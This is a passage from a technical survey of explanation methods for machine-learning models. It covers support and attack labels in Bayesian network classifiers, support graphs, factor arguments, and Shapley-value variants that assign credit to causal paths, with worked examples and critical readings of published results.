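Fracture also affects retraining. Suppose one network computes y = k|x| with a single slope k, while another has separate slopes for positive and negative x, and all the slopes start at 1. They give the same output for every input. If we retrain only the slopes, on positive inputs alone, until y = 2x there, the network with one slope will return 2 for x = −1, and the network with two slopes will still return 1.

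In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built networks by hand to capture the symmetry of |x| and trained others from scratch to fit the same function. They then repeatedly retrained each network on x ≥ 0 only, towards a new slope and back again, and measured the error on x < 0. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, and so did the Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images.

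The result holds only for some kinds of retraining, since even the hand-built networks lost their symmetry when the new slope was too far from the old one. The well-organised networks came from hand design or human selection, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often two ordinary training runs would differ this much. But Lehman and Stanley found that training new networks to copy the well-organised internals also reduced forgetting, which is evidence that the internals were responsible.

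### Similar inputs and deep-fidelity

A single network can also reach similar outputs through different intermediate values. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a second assumption, that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Albini and colleagues tested this idea on three kinds of neural classifier, using pairs of similar inputs:

- For text, they translated each passage into French and back.
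- For images, they added random noise.
- For a table of criminal records, they paired records that differed in one feature.

They kept the pairs for which the predicted probability changed by less than 5% and compared the activations, the values of the neurons in between. For two lists of activations a and b, they measured the relative difference as

d(a, b) = 2 × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| / (Σ|aᵢ| + Σ|bᵢ|)

which runs from 0 for identical lists to 2, or 200%. The average difference was between 19.2% and 41.3%, depending on the classifier.

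So similar outputs do not guarantee similar activations. It is less clear whether the networks used different features, because noise in an image can shift many activations slightly without changing which features a network relies on. To judge whether 19.2% is large, we would also want the same figure for pairs of unrelated inputs.

Albini and colleagues concluded that similar inputs and outputs need not have similar explanations. They proposed a criterion called deep-fidelity, which requires similar explanations only when the activations are similar too. Their non-shallow explanations give each intermediate neuron, or group of neurons, a number called its strength. When they kept only the pairs whose activations differed by less than 20%, the average difference between the strengths fell by between 32.2% and 55.8%.

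This is partly true because of how strength is defined. In the classifier for criminal records, the strength of a hidden neuron is the size of its activation times the weight of its link to the output. The weights are fixed, so similar activations must produce similar strengths. The test confirms that the explanations follow the network's internal values, but not that the chosen neurons are the right ones to show.

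Deep-fidelity is also easy to satisfy, since a method that gave every input the same explanation would pass. *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019) defines two conditions. A layer is explainable if similar activations imply similar explanations, which is close to deep-fidelity, and it is consistent if similar explanations imply similar activations. A method with a constant explanation would fail the consistency condition unless the activations hardly varied.

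Consistency is closer to what Rago and colleagues want, because they object to identical explanations for classifiers that work differently. Albini and colleagues offer some evidence that their own method is consistent. Across the pairs with similar inputs and outputs, the strengths varied considerably, as did the activations.

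## Labelled graphs of influence in Bayesian network classifiers

Rago and colleagues' method, influence-driven explanation, builds a graph from the classifier's own influences, so two classifiers with different influences can get different explanations even if their outputs always agree. It also labels each link by its effect for the given input, such as whether it makes the current value of its target more or less likely.

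### Building the graph

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of influences, either the full set or the input-output set.
2. Choose the labels, and for each label state a property that an influence must have to receive it.
3. Test every influence against every property for the given input, and attach the label wherever the property holds.
4. Keep the variables that have a path of labelled links to the output, and drop the rest.

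Rago and colleagues keep the largest graph that passes step 4. This graph is unique for a given input and output if no influence can have two labels at once, so rerunning the method gives the same graph. LIME's explanation can change between runs because it relies on random samples.

The algorithm in the preprint works backwards from the output. It tests the influences on the output, moves to the variable at the start of each one, and repeats. As printed, it also follows links that fail every test, so it can return links with no labelled path to the output. Anyone who implements it has to add the check in step 4.

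### Support and attack

The strictest version of support and attack is the monotonic one. Let y* be the current value of a target y. Then, for an influence from x to y,

x attacks y if P(y*) < P(y* | x := x′) for every other value x′ of x

x supports y if P(y*) > P(y* | x := x′) for every other value x′ of x

Here P(y*) is the probability of y* for the current input. P(y* | x := x′) is its probability after an intervention that sets x to x′ while the other influences on y keep their values. So x supports y if every change to x would make the current value of y less likely.

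The condition about the other influences comes from Rago and colleagues' verbal description. Their formula keeps only the other assigned inputs fixed, so the rain label could change with temperature. Both readings lead to the same labels in the rain example, where the day has low wind, mild temperature and low pressure, and the classifier returns "rain" and "stay in".

| Link | Current probability of the target's value | Probability after changing the source | Difference | Label |
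|---|---|---|---|---|
| low pressure → rain | 0.82 | 0.05 | +0.77 | support |
| mild temperature → rain | 0.82 | 0.95 | −0.13 | attack |
| rain → stay in | 0.60 | 0.04 | +0.56 | support |
| low wind → stay in | 0.60 | 0.86 | −0.26 | attack |
| mild temperature → stay in | 0.60 | 0.86 | −0.26 | attack |

For the link from rain to "stay in", we set the label to "no rain" without changing pressure or temperature. The published graphs contain only the labels. The preprint suggests adding scores later, using differences like those in the fourth column.

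Variables with many values often fail the monotonic test, because one exception among the other values removes the label. Suppose temperature could also be cold, and cold weather multiplied the odds of rain by 1/3. With low pressure, the probability of rain would be 0.75 on a cold day, 0.82 on a mild one and 0.95 on a hot one. Mild temperature would get no monotonic label, since changing it to cold lowers the probability of rain and changing it to hot raises it.

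The stochastic version replaces "every other value" with an average over the other values, weighted by how common they are:

x attacks y if P(y*) < Σ P(x′) P(y* | x := x′) / Σ P(x′)

x supports y if P(y*) > Σ P(x′) P(y* | x := x′) / Σ P(x′)

Both sums run over the values x′ that x does not currently have, and P(x′) is the prior probability of x′. If hot days are twice as common as cold ones, the average in our example is (0.75 + 2 × 0.95)/3 = 0.88. This is above 0.82, so mild temperature is a stochastic attack on rain, although rain would be even less likely on a cold day.

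Every monotonic label is also a stochastic label, and the two versions are the same when all the variables have two values, as in the table above. In the original rain example, temperature has three values, and low and medium temperature have the same effect on rain. The monotonic graph therefore omits the link from medium temperature to rain, while the stochastic graph includes it as an attack.

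Monotonic labels guarantee a property that Rago and colleagues call dialectical monotonicity. If the other influences on a target stay fixed, changing an attacker always makes the target's current value more likely, and changing a supporter always makes it less likely. They believe people naturally expect this of an explanation. However, this requirement can leave the graph nearly empty, or with only the output.

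### Links that change the label

A third version concerns changes in the target's value, not just in its probability. Let x* be the current value of x, let z stand for the current values of the other influences on y, and write y(x, z) for the label that the classifier returns. The preprint defines two kinds of link:

- x is critical to y if y(x′, z) ≠ y* for every x′ other than x*.
- x is a potential influence on y if it is not critical, but y(x*, z′) = y* and y(x′, z′) ≠ y* for some x′ and some setting z′ of the other influences.

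Changing a critical variable is certain to change the target's label. Changing a potential influence would do so in some circumstances, perhaps only if other variables had different values.

On our example day, this version keeps only two links, pressure → rain and rain → stay in, and both are critical. High pressure would change "rain" to "no rain", and "no rain" would change "stay in" to "go out". Temperature has no link to rain, because the rain label is the same on mild and hot days at either pressure. Neither temperature nor wind has a link to "stay in". Mild weather and low wind both count against staying in, so if the classifier returns "stay in" despite one of them, changing that one cannot reverse the decision.

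Rago and colleagues prove that every critical link is a monotonic support. A monotonic support is not critical whenever a change lowers the probability of a label but does not change the label.

LIME and SHAP also fit this scheme, as shallow explanations. Rago and colleagues apply them to the input-output set and use the sign of each attribution to label it as a support or an attack. On our example day, SHAP yields a support from pressure to "stay in" and attacks from wind and temperature. Using only the signs discards the sizes of the attributions, which many SHAP users care about, but it makes it possible to compare all the methods link by link.

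### A chain that carries nothing

In the five-link graph, mild temperature attacks rain, and rain supports staying in. A reader could easily conclude from this path that mild weather counts against staying in partly because it makes rain less likely.

The conclusion is false even though both links are correct. Changing the weather from mild to hot raises the odds of rain from 4.5 to 18, but the next classifier receives the label "rain" either way. The change therefore has no effect through rain, and the whole rise from 0.60 to 0.86 comes through the direct link from temperature to "stay in".

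Scores would not prevent the mistake. Multiplying the differences along the path gives −0.13 × 0.56 = −0.07, which looks like a small but real effect. This product would be correct for a different classifier that averaged its prediction over both rain labels, weighted by their probabilities. In that classifier, raising the probability of rain from 0.82 to 0.95 would raise the probability of staying in from 0.50 to 0.57, even with the direct effect of temperature held fixed.

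This does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose an intermediate label has two possible values. If an input attacks the current label, changing that input makes the current label more probable. The classifier chose that label because it was already the more probable of the two, so the label stays the same, and changing only the attacker can never have an effect further along through that label. With three or more possible labels there are exceptions, since another label may gain even more probability than the current one.

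A path can also consist only of supports and still transmit no effect to the label. On a hot day with low pressure and low wind, the hot weather supports rain, because mild weather would cut the probability of rain from 0.95 to 0.82. Rain supports staying in. But the label would stay the same if the weather were mild, so temperature again has no effect through rain.

Critical links are safer to chain. Changing pressure is certain to change the rain label, and changing the rain label is certain to change the decision, so changing pressure must change the decision. This holds for any path of critical links that is the only route from the input to the output.

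It fails if routes split and rejoin. For example, a program might copy a bit into two intermediate variables and return 1 when the copies differ. Changing the bit changes each copy, and changing either copy alone would change the output, so all four links are critical. But the copies never differ, so the output is 0 whatever the bit is.

In the original example by Rago and colleagues, the classifier also predicts rain at every temperature when pressure is low. Their stochastic graph shows medium temperature attacking rain, but their counterfactual graph omits this link. The counterfactual graph is more useful to someone who wants to know how a change in the weather would affect the prediction.

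### Tests on nine datasets

Rago and colleagues tested the method on six naive Bayes classifiers and three chain classifiers, with at most 250 test cases for each. The table gives the share of influences that the monotonic graph labels, the share of links labelled by each of the other methods that violate dialectical monotonicity, and how often the monotonic graph agrees with LIME.

| Dataset | Classifier | Labelled by monotonic graph | Violations: stochastic | Violations: LIME | Violations: SHAP | Monotonic graph agrees with LIME |
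|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | naive Bayes | 83.6% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| Votes | naive Bayes | 100% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| Parole | naive Bayes | 65.9% | 13.3% | 13.2% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| German | naive Bayes | 51.6% | 18.5% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 50.1% |
| COMPAS | naive Bayes | 65.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 65.7% |
| Car | naive Bayes | 60.4% | 16.8% | 18.5% | 17.4% | 59.1% |
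| Emotions | chain | 15.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.9% | 15.0% |
| Child | chain | 80.5% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Asia | chain | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Rago and colleagues' tables present the shares of links between class variables given earlier, such as 64% for Child, as shares of the links in the explanations. These figures must instead describe the full set of influences before labelling. On Child, the counterfactual graph labels only 62.2% of the influences in total, so it cannot contain links between class variables amounting to 64%.

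The monotonic graph has no violations by definition. The stochastic graph has none on Votes and Asia, where every variable has two values and the two graphs are identical. The preprint reports that the stochastic graph has significantly fewer violations than the other methods on all the naive Bayes classifiers, but on Parole its figure is slightly higher than LIME's. Most of the gaps between methods are small, except on COMPAS, where SHAP's figure is 22.7%.

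On Child, the stochastic graph does worse than both LIME and SHAP. Rago and colleagues attribute this to its greater depth. The percentages are not fully comparable, since each covers only the links that the method labelled, and most of the influences in Child run between class variables, which LIME and SHAP never use as the start of a link. The result still shows that using the right links does not guarantee reliable labels.

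The monotonic graph agrees with LIME on 99.1% of links for Votes and only 8.3% for Child. Rago and colleagues calculate agreement by dividing the number of links that both methods label in the same way by the number of links in the input-output set. The low figures need careful interpretation because the methods can't agree on a link that only one of them can contain.

Asia, for example, has two inputs and six class variables, so the input-output set has 2 × 6 = 12 links if every class variable counts as an output. The full set has eight links, and only three of them start at an input. Agreement can therefore be at most 3/12, or 25%. The reported figure is also 25%, so the two methods agree on every link that both sets contain.

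For Child, the same calculation gives a maximum of 9 links out of 91, or 9.9%, so the reported 8.3% is most of the possible agreement. The preprint calls this 91.7% disagreement, which could mislead readers into thinking that LIME and the monotonic graph contradict each other on nine links out of ten.

The preprint gives the same reason for the low agreement on Emotions, but there the two sets are almost identical, so the monotonic test is the more likely cause. The researchers divided each input into nine ranges, and an influence gets a monotonic label only if all eight alternatives push the probability in the same direction. Only 15.7% of the influences meet this condition. The stochastic graph agrees with LIME on 65.0%.

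The naive Bayes results are consistent with this account. On all six datasets, the agreement rate is within 1.5 percentage points of the share of links that the monotonic graph labels. LIME labels every link on these datasets, and where the monotonic graph also has a label, the two nearly always match. For a classifier without intermediate variables, the monotonic graph's main advantage over LIME's signs is that it leaves a link unlabelled when no simple label would be accurate.

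SHAP differs more from the other methods. On Votes, it labels 7.3% of the links as attacks, compared with 22.9% for LIME and for both the monotonic and stochastic graphs.

To test an influence, the method needs one prediction for each value of the source variable, so the total grows in proportion to the combined number of values of all the variables. A monotonic graph for Child takes at most 60 predictions, compared with 5,000 for LIME. Rago and colleagues measured 40 milliseconds per prediction for their most complex chain classifier. At that speed, the graph would take at most 2.4 seconds and LIME would take 200. The saving depends on access to the classifier's intermediate variables.

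Counterfactual graphs take much more computation, because the search for potential influences must check combinations of values. Rago and colleagues could not compute them for German or COMPAS. On Votes, only 3.0% of the influences were critical and 74.1% were potential, because 16 inputs affect one label and changing a single input seldom reverses the result.

### Age in the Child network

The Child network diagnoses heart disease in newborns. Rago and colleagues discuss a case in which it predicts TGA, a defect in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are switched, with a probability of 87.9%. According to SHAP, the baby's age supports this diagnosis. Changing the age to one for which this support disappears makes TGA more likely, although one would expect it to make TGA less likely.

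The SHAP value may still be correct, because it is an average that includes situations in which most of the other findings are missing. That average can be positive even if the effect is negative for this baby, whose other findings are all known. But a reader may be misled by taking "support" as a prediction about what would happen if the age changed. The sign of a SHAP value doesn't justify that prediction, unlike a monotonic label, which justifies it for the link it is attached to.

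In the monotonic graph, age instead attacks an intermediate variable called Sick. Rago and colleagues say that this leaves no room for misunderstanding, which seems too optimistic. Sick has two values, yes and no. If the Child classifier passes on labels in the same way as the rain classifier, changing the age alone cannot affect the diagnosis through Sick, so the rise in the probability of TGA must come from the direct influence of age on the diagnosis. A reader who followed the arrow from age to Sick and onwards would then have a plausible medical explanation based on a path through which the change in age has no effect on the diagnosis.

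### Support graphs

Reversing the arrows that start at class variables suits chain classifiers. In a general Bayesian network, however, any variable can be evidence for any other, and information can travel along an arrow in either direction.

Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, use a support graph to explain such networks to lawyers and judges, who are more used to arguments than to probabilities. Their small example has five variables. A motive makes both a crime and a psychologist's report of a motive more likely. The suspect's DNA matches the sample if the suspect committed the crime or has an identical twin who could have left the sample.

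The last two facts cannot be chained. Having a twin makes a DNA match more likely, and a match makes guilt more likely, but having a twin does not make guilt more likely. With the probabilities that Timmer and colleagues list, the chance that the suspect committed the crime is about 3% before any evidence and 78% after a DNA match. If we then learn that the suspect has a twin, the chance falls back to 3%, because the twin accounts for the match equally well. The chain fails here because guilt and having a twin can both lead to a match, whereas in the earlier case it failed because a label did not change.

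The algorithm for support graphs avoids such chains by construction. It starts from the variable of interest and adds supporters in three ways:

- It can add a parent of the current variable.
- It can add a child, and then rules out that child's other parents further along the branch, unless an arrow joins them to the current variable.
- It can add another parent of a shared child, and then rules out the child.

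Each branch also excludes variables it has already used, which prevents circular arguments. The algorithm adds motive, DNA match and twin as separate supporters of the crime, then adds the psychologist's report as a supporter of motive. It does not link the twin to the DNA match.

The full set of influences that Rago and colleagues use would omit motive → crime and twin → crime, just as it omitted season → rain and wind → rain in the earlier examples.

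A support graph depends only on the network and the variable of interest, so one can build it before any evidence arrives and reuse it. Timmer and colleagues also prove that two networks get the same support graph if they differ only in arrow directions that don't affect which variables are independent. For a chain classifier this would be a drawback, because reversing an arrow between two labels changes which one the classifier predicts first.

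In the worst case, the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of variables, because a variable can appear once for each set of ruled-out variables. If the network has no loops, even ignoring arrow directions, each variable appears exactly once.

The links in a support graph have no labels or strengths. A second phase adds the observations, builds arguments such as "the psychologist reports a motive, so the suspect had a motive", and ranks them by a strength computed from the network's probabilities. "Attack" has another meaning here, which is that one argument contradicts a conclusion of another.

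### Factor arguments

*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) proposed a way to measure what a whole path contributes, which neither influence-driven explanations nor support graphs do. In the Asia network, for example, bronchitis affects shortness of breath directly. It is also evidence of smoking, which makes lung cancer more likely, and lung cancer also causes shortness of breath. SHAP can show that bronchitis matters, but not which of the two paths matters more.

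A factor argument is a path, or several joined paths, from observations to a target. The calculation moves along it one probability table at a time. Let φ be a table that involves the variable Y, and let Δ₁, …, Δₙ be the evidence that has arrived so far about the table's other variables. An observed variable has evidence of 1 for its observed value and 0 for the rest. The evidence passed on to Y is

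Δ_Y = Σ φ · Δ₁ · … · Δₙ / Σ φ

where both sums run over the values of every variable in the table except Y. The division removes what the table implies about Y without any evidence. If several tables in the argument lead to the same variable, one multiplies their results. The strength of the argument for a value t of the target is the natural logarithm of the evidence for t divided by the average evidence for the other values. It is positive for an argument in favour of t and negative for one against it.

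We can apply this to the path from low pressure through rain to staying in. Suppose low pressure has a probability of 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it doesn't, and rain has a probability of 6/7 on days for staying in and 1/7 on other days. These tables give the factors of 9 and 6 in our example. Observing low pressure passes evidence of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 against it. The next step gives

stay in: 6/7 × 0.9 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 0.79

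go out: 1/7 × 0.9 + 6/7 × 0.1 = 0.21

The ratio is 3.7, so the path multiplies the odds of staying in by 3.7 and has a strength of 1.3. The chain classifier multiplies the odds by 6 because it treats its predicted label as certain.

The same method gives the path from mild temperature through rain a strength of about −0.5. This is a real effect in a network that passes on probabilities, but the path has no effect in the chain classifier. A method for measuring paths therefore has to match how the program passes information along them, which can differ between programs with the same graph and tables.

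Factor arguments do handle paths that the network blocks. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, note that an argument has zero strength if its observations and its target are independent along the paths it uses. For example, an argument from a twin to the crime through an unobserved DNA test correctly gets zero strength.

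They also give a rule for when to present paths together. Two arguments are independent if multiplying their separate effects gives the effect of the combined argument. Suppose C is true only when A and B are both true, and A and B are fair coin flips. Learning that either one is true triples the odds of C. Multiplying the two effects gives a factor of 9, which would raise the probability of C from 1/4 to 3/4. But if A and B are both true, C is certain, so an explanation has to present them as one argument. In practice the method tolerates small differences. Sevilla found that the two paths from bronchitis to shortness of breath interact so weakly that one can present them separately.

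According to Sevilla and colleagues, support graphs do not separate the contributions of the different premises in a step. But their own measure is only approximate, and they call the formula for a single step purely heuristic. Sevilla tested the measure by multiplying the prior odds of a target by the effects of all the arguments found, and comparing the result with message passing, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities in these networks. Over 200 random queries, the mean error in the probability was 7.8 percentage points on Asia and 8.6 on Alarm, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables. Ignoring the evidence gave errors of 17.2 and 22.4 points.

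The results on Alarm were much less impressive when measured in log-odds. The median error was 1.63 with the arguments and 1.62 without them. Sevilla suggests that the cause may be the limits on path length and complexity, which kept the computation manageable.

In the later paper, Sevilla and colleagues tested the method on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables. Compared with message passing, its mean error in the probability was between 0.07 and 0.14, and its rank correlation was at least 0.92. It got the order of the probabilities mostly right but tended to overstate the strength of the arguments. Message passing is itself approximate in networks with loops, such as Asia, so these errors are not measured against the true probabilities. The number of possible paths grows very quickly with network size, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend the current version for networks of around 20 variables.

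So factor arguments seem good enough for choosing which paths to show, but not for reporting how far each path moved the probability.

### An extension to causal models

In *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022) extend labelled graphs from Bayesian networks to causal models in which each internal variable is computed from its parents by a fixed equation, without probabilities. They redefine the labels for variables whose values have an order. A variable supports another if raising it never lowers the other and lowering it never raises the other. It attacks another if raising it never raises the other and lowering it never lowers the other. In both cases, at least one change to the first variable must change the second.

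Their example is a group deciding whether to enter a pizzeria. The group enters if the place seems Italian, which it does if the menu has "margherita" spelled correctly and no pineapple. When the spelling is right and there is no pineapple, the graph has a support from spelling to "Italian", an attack from pineapple to "Italian", and a support from "Italian" to "enter".

These labels differ from the earlier ones, which concern the target's current value. Under the earlier definition, the absence of pineapple would support the conclusion that the place is Italian. Under the causal definition, pineapple attacks "Italian" even though it is absent, because adding it would lower the value of "Italian" from 1 to 0.

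If every variable has two values, changing the variable at the start of any labelled link changes the variable at its end. These links therefore behave like critical ones. When a path of such links is the only route from an input to the output, changing the input changes the output, so adding pineapple would indeed keep the group out.

The drawback is that the graph omits influences that appear only when more than one variable changes. If the menu already has pineapple, correcting the spelling makes no difference to whether the place seems Italian, so the graph has no link from spelling. Rago, Baroni and Toni acknowledge that their labels don't cover such cases.

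Suppose all three sensors are on in the fire alarm example from the previous section. In Model 1 (M = A and B, Y = M or C), switching off M or C alone leaves the alarm on, so the graph has supports from A and B to M but no link to the alarm. In Model 2 (N = A or C, K = B or C, Y = N and K), the graph has supports from N and K to the alarm, but none from any sensor to N or K. The graphs correctly distinguish the two models, but neither connects any sensor to the alarm, even though the alarm is on because of the sensors.

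## Dividing credit along paths

Support and attack labels don't show how much each link contributed, and factor arguments measure paths only in Bayesian networks. Several methods extend the Shapley value to divide credit along the paths of a graph for any model, as long as someone supplies the graph. They address a weakness of ordinary attributions, which assign each input only one number and so can't show both its direct effect and its effect through other variables.

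### Direct and total effects

Suppose a model computes f = X₁ + 3X₂, and in the world X₁ determines X₂ by the rule X₂ = 2X₁. If X₁ = 1, then X₂ = 2 and the output is 1 + 6 = 7. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, there are 7 units of credit to divide.

The direct effect of X₁ is its effect with X₂ held fixed. Raising X₁ from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the output. The total effect lets X₂ respond, so the same change adds 7. For X₂, the direct and total effects are both 6. No single number for X₁ can equal both 1 and 7. We can't simply report total effects either, because attributions have to add up to the change in the output, and 7 + 6 = 13. The 6 units that pass from X₁ through X₂ appear in both totals. Each version of the Shapley value divides them differently:

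| Shapley values | What happens to absent inputs | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | they stay at the baseline | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional | they take values that fit the inputs already present | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Asymmetric | as above, but causes always enter before their effects | 7 | 0 |
| Causal | they respond only to their causes | 4 | 3 |

Independent values include only direct effects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Shapley Values* that these values ignore root causes, such as genetic markers, that act through other variables. Conditional values split the credit evenly, as they did between wind and pressure in the rain example.

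In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. This restriction gives up symmetry, the Shapley axiom that requires equal credit for equally informative inputs. Here, introducing X₁ moves the output from 0 to 7, and introducing X₂ afterward changes nothing. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) shows that in a linear case like this one, the asymmetric value of the first variable equals its total effect.

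Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders but intervene on each input instead of observing it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) separates absent inputs that are downstream of a present input, and so respond to it, from those that are not. If X₁ comes first, the credits are 7 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, as before. If X₂ comes first, setting it to 2 leaves X₁ at 0, because an effect does not change its cause. The output rises to 6, and X₁ then adds 1. The average credits are 4 for X₁ and 3 for X₂.

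Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect part. The 4 units for X₁ are 1 direct and 3 indirect. The direct part is right, but the indirect part is only half of the 6 units that X₁ contributes through X₂, because in half of the orders those units have already been credited to X₂.

This problem gets worse in longer chains, where the credit is split more ways. Suppose a chain has four variables, each after the first copies the one before it, and the model returns the last. Whichever variable comes first in the order gets all the credit, so each causal value is a quarter of the output. With ten variables, the first in the chain would get a tenth, although its total effect would be the same.

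Asymmetric values avoid this problem but depend heavily on the order the user states. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that computes XOR from two independent fair bits. When the output is 1, each bit has a value of 1/4. If the user states that the first bit precedes the second, even with a causal link of zero strength, the values become 0 and 1/2. The first bit alone gives no information about the XOR, so the second gets all the credit.

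If we assign credit to links, we don't have to choose. In our example, the link from X₁ to f gets 1, the link from X₁ to X₂ gets 6, and the link from X₂ to f gets 6. The direct effect of X₁ is the credit on its link to f, and its total effect is the sum of the credit on its two outgoing links.

### Routes that cancel

Now suppose the model computes f = 6X₁ − 3X₂, with the same rule X₂ = 2X₁. X₁ could be hours of exercise, X₂ the snacks eaten afterwards, and f the predicted weight loss. For X₁ = 1, the output is 6 − 6 = 0, the same as the baseline. The total effect of exercise is zero because its direct effect (+6) and its effect through snacks (−6) cancel.

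The asymmetric values are 0 and 0, just as they would be for a model that ignored both inputs. Independent values are 6 and −6, which reveals that both inputs matter but not that the exercise caused the snacking. Causal values are 3 and −3. On links, the credits are:

- exercise → weight loss: +6
- exercise → snacks: −6
- snacks → weight loss: −6

If the person stops snacking after exercise, the link from exercise to snacks breaks and the predicted weight loss rises from 0 to 6. A reader could work out this increase from the link credits but not from a total effect of zero.

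Cancelling routes also matter for fairness. Raskutti and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as the requirement that intervening on a protected attribute does not change the distribution of predictions. If X₁ were a protected attribute, this model would meet the requirement, even though changing X₁ alone would change the prediction by 6.

### Explanation boundaries

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) introduced a method that computes link credits for any kind of model, including those with discrete variables. The method explains the change in output between a baseline input x′ and the actual input x.

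The method uses an explanation boundary, a cut that divides the graph into a data side and a model side. Variables with no incoming links must be on the data side, the output must be on the model side, and no link may run from the model side to the data side. We choose where to draw the boundary, and so which part of the graph counts as the model. The model's inputs are the data-side variables with links that cross the boundary.

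Our first example has two boundaries. If X₁ and X₂ are both on the data side, the model is f itself, and the crossing links have credits of 1 and 6, which are the independent Shapley values. If only X₁ is on the data side, the model includes the rule that produces X₂. Both crossing links then start at X₁, and their credits of 1 and 6 add up to X₁'s asymmetric value of 7.

Wang and colleagues use boundaries to reinterpret the dispute over conditional Shapley values. They argue that values which seem unfaithful to a program can be faithful to a larger system that contains it. For conditional values without a causal graph, the larger system fills in the missing inputs from the others, then runs the program. Giving wind credit for the rain prediction is correct for that system. But someone who asks about a classifier probably isn't thinking of a system that also fills in missing inputs.

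Shapley Flow satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits of the links that cross any boundary add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Linearity:** the credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their credits.
- **Dummy:** a link that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Boundary consistency:** a link gets the same credit for every boundary it crosses.

Wang and colleagues prove that only this way of assigning credit to links satisfies all four properties. Efficiency and boundary consistency together imply that credit behaves like a flow, so the total credit entering an intermediate variable equals the total leaving it.

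### The depth-first algorithm

To compute the credits, we can think of each link as a channel that holds the last value sent along it.

1. Start with every channel holding its baseline value.
2. Choose an order for the starting variables and for the outgoing links of each variable.
3. Send the actual value of the first starting variable along its first link and recompute the variable at the other end. Pass the result on immediately along that variable's first link, and continue until the output changes or stays the same.
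4. Credit the change in the output to every link on the path just followed.
5. Return to the most recent variable with unused links and follow the next one, until every path is done.
6. Repeat this for all possible orders and average the credits.

Computer scientists call this way of exploring a graph depth-first search. Let Π be the set of path orders that it can produce, and let ν(L) be the output after updating the paths in the list L. The credit of path i is

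φ(i) = (1/|Π|) × Σ [ ν(paths up to and including i) − ν(paths before i) ]

where the sum runs over the orders in Π. The credit of a link is the sum of the credits of all the paths that contain it.

We can test this on the two fire alarms with the same outputs. Model 1 computes M = A and B, then Y = M or C. Model 2 computes N = A or C and K = B or C, then Y = N and K. We again change all three sensors from 0 to 1. In Model 2, if the smoke detector C comes first, it sends its new value to either N or K, and the alarm stays off. The alarm sounds when C sends its value to the other one, so that second path gets the credit. The averages over all orders are as follows.

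| Link in Model 1 | Credit | Link in Model 2 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → M | 1/6 | A → N | 1/6 |
| B → M | 1/6 | B → K | 1/6 |
| C → Y | 2/3 | C → N | 1/3 |
| M → Y | 1/3 | C → K | 1/3 |
| | | N → Y | 1/2 |
| | | K → Y | 1/2 |

In both models, the sensors' outgoing credits are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which are their ordinary Shapley values. Shapley Flow therefore satisfies implementation invariance for the inputs while showing different links inside the two models.

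The depth-first order makes this work. If we updated the four paths of Model 2 in any order, each would get 1/4 by symmetry, and the total for C would be 1/2. C's credit would then depend on whether we had looked inside the model, which would violate boundary consistency.

When the graph and the model are linear, users can infer from link credits what would happen if a link broke, as Wang and colleagues suggest. This does not hold in general. In Model 1, C → Y has a credit of 2/3, but breaking it leaves the alarm on because of M. In Model 2, N → Y has a smaller credit of 1/2, but breaking it turns the alarm off.

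The reason is that routes can interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) breaks a total effect into three terms:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect + interaction

Suppose f = X₁ × X₂ and X₂ is a copy of X₁. Raising X₁ from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 0, because X₂ is held at 0, and an indirect effect of 0, because the X₁ in the product is held at 0 while X₂ rises. The total effect is 1, and all of it comes from the interaction between the two routes. Shapley Flow credits each route with 1/2, although breaking either one would return the output to 0. Its credits divide the output change fairly, but predicting the effect of breaking a particular link requires running the model with that link broken.

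### Tests of Shapley Flow

For linear models, one can calculate the direct and indirect effects exactly. Wang and colleagues did this for a synthetic dataset based on a random graph of ten variables and for a nutrition survey of 9,932 people, and compared the results with those of four methods. The table shows the mean absolute errors over 1,000 test cases.

| Method | Direct, nutrition | Direct, synthetic | Indirect, nutrition | Indirect, synthetic |
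|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric values | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The perfect score for Shapley Flow confirms that the algorithm works as intended, but it does not test whether the graph is accurate. The reference values for the indirect effects came from interventions in the same graph that Wang and colleagues gave the method. If that graph misrepresented how age affects blood pressure, the error would still be zero. Asymmetric values also have no error for variables without causes in the graph, so their errors come from variables further along.

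A second test used boosted decision trees to predict survival from the nutrition data. It compared a 40-year-old with a baseline person aged 35. A positive attribution means a higher predicted risk of death. Age received an attribution of 0.1 with independent Shapley values, 0.16 with asymmetric ones and −0.26 with conditional ones. The conditional value makes being five years older appear to protect against death.

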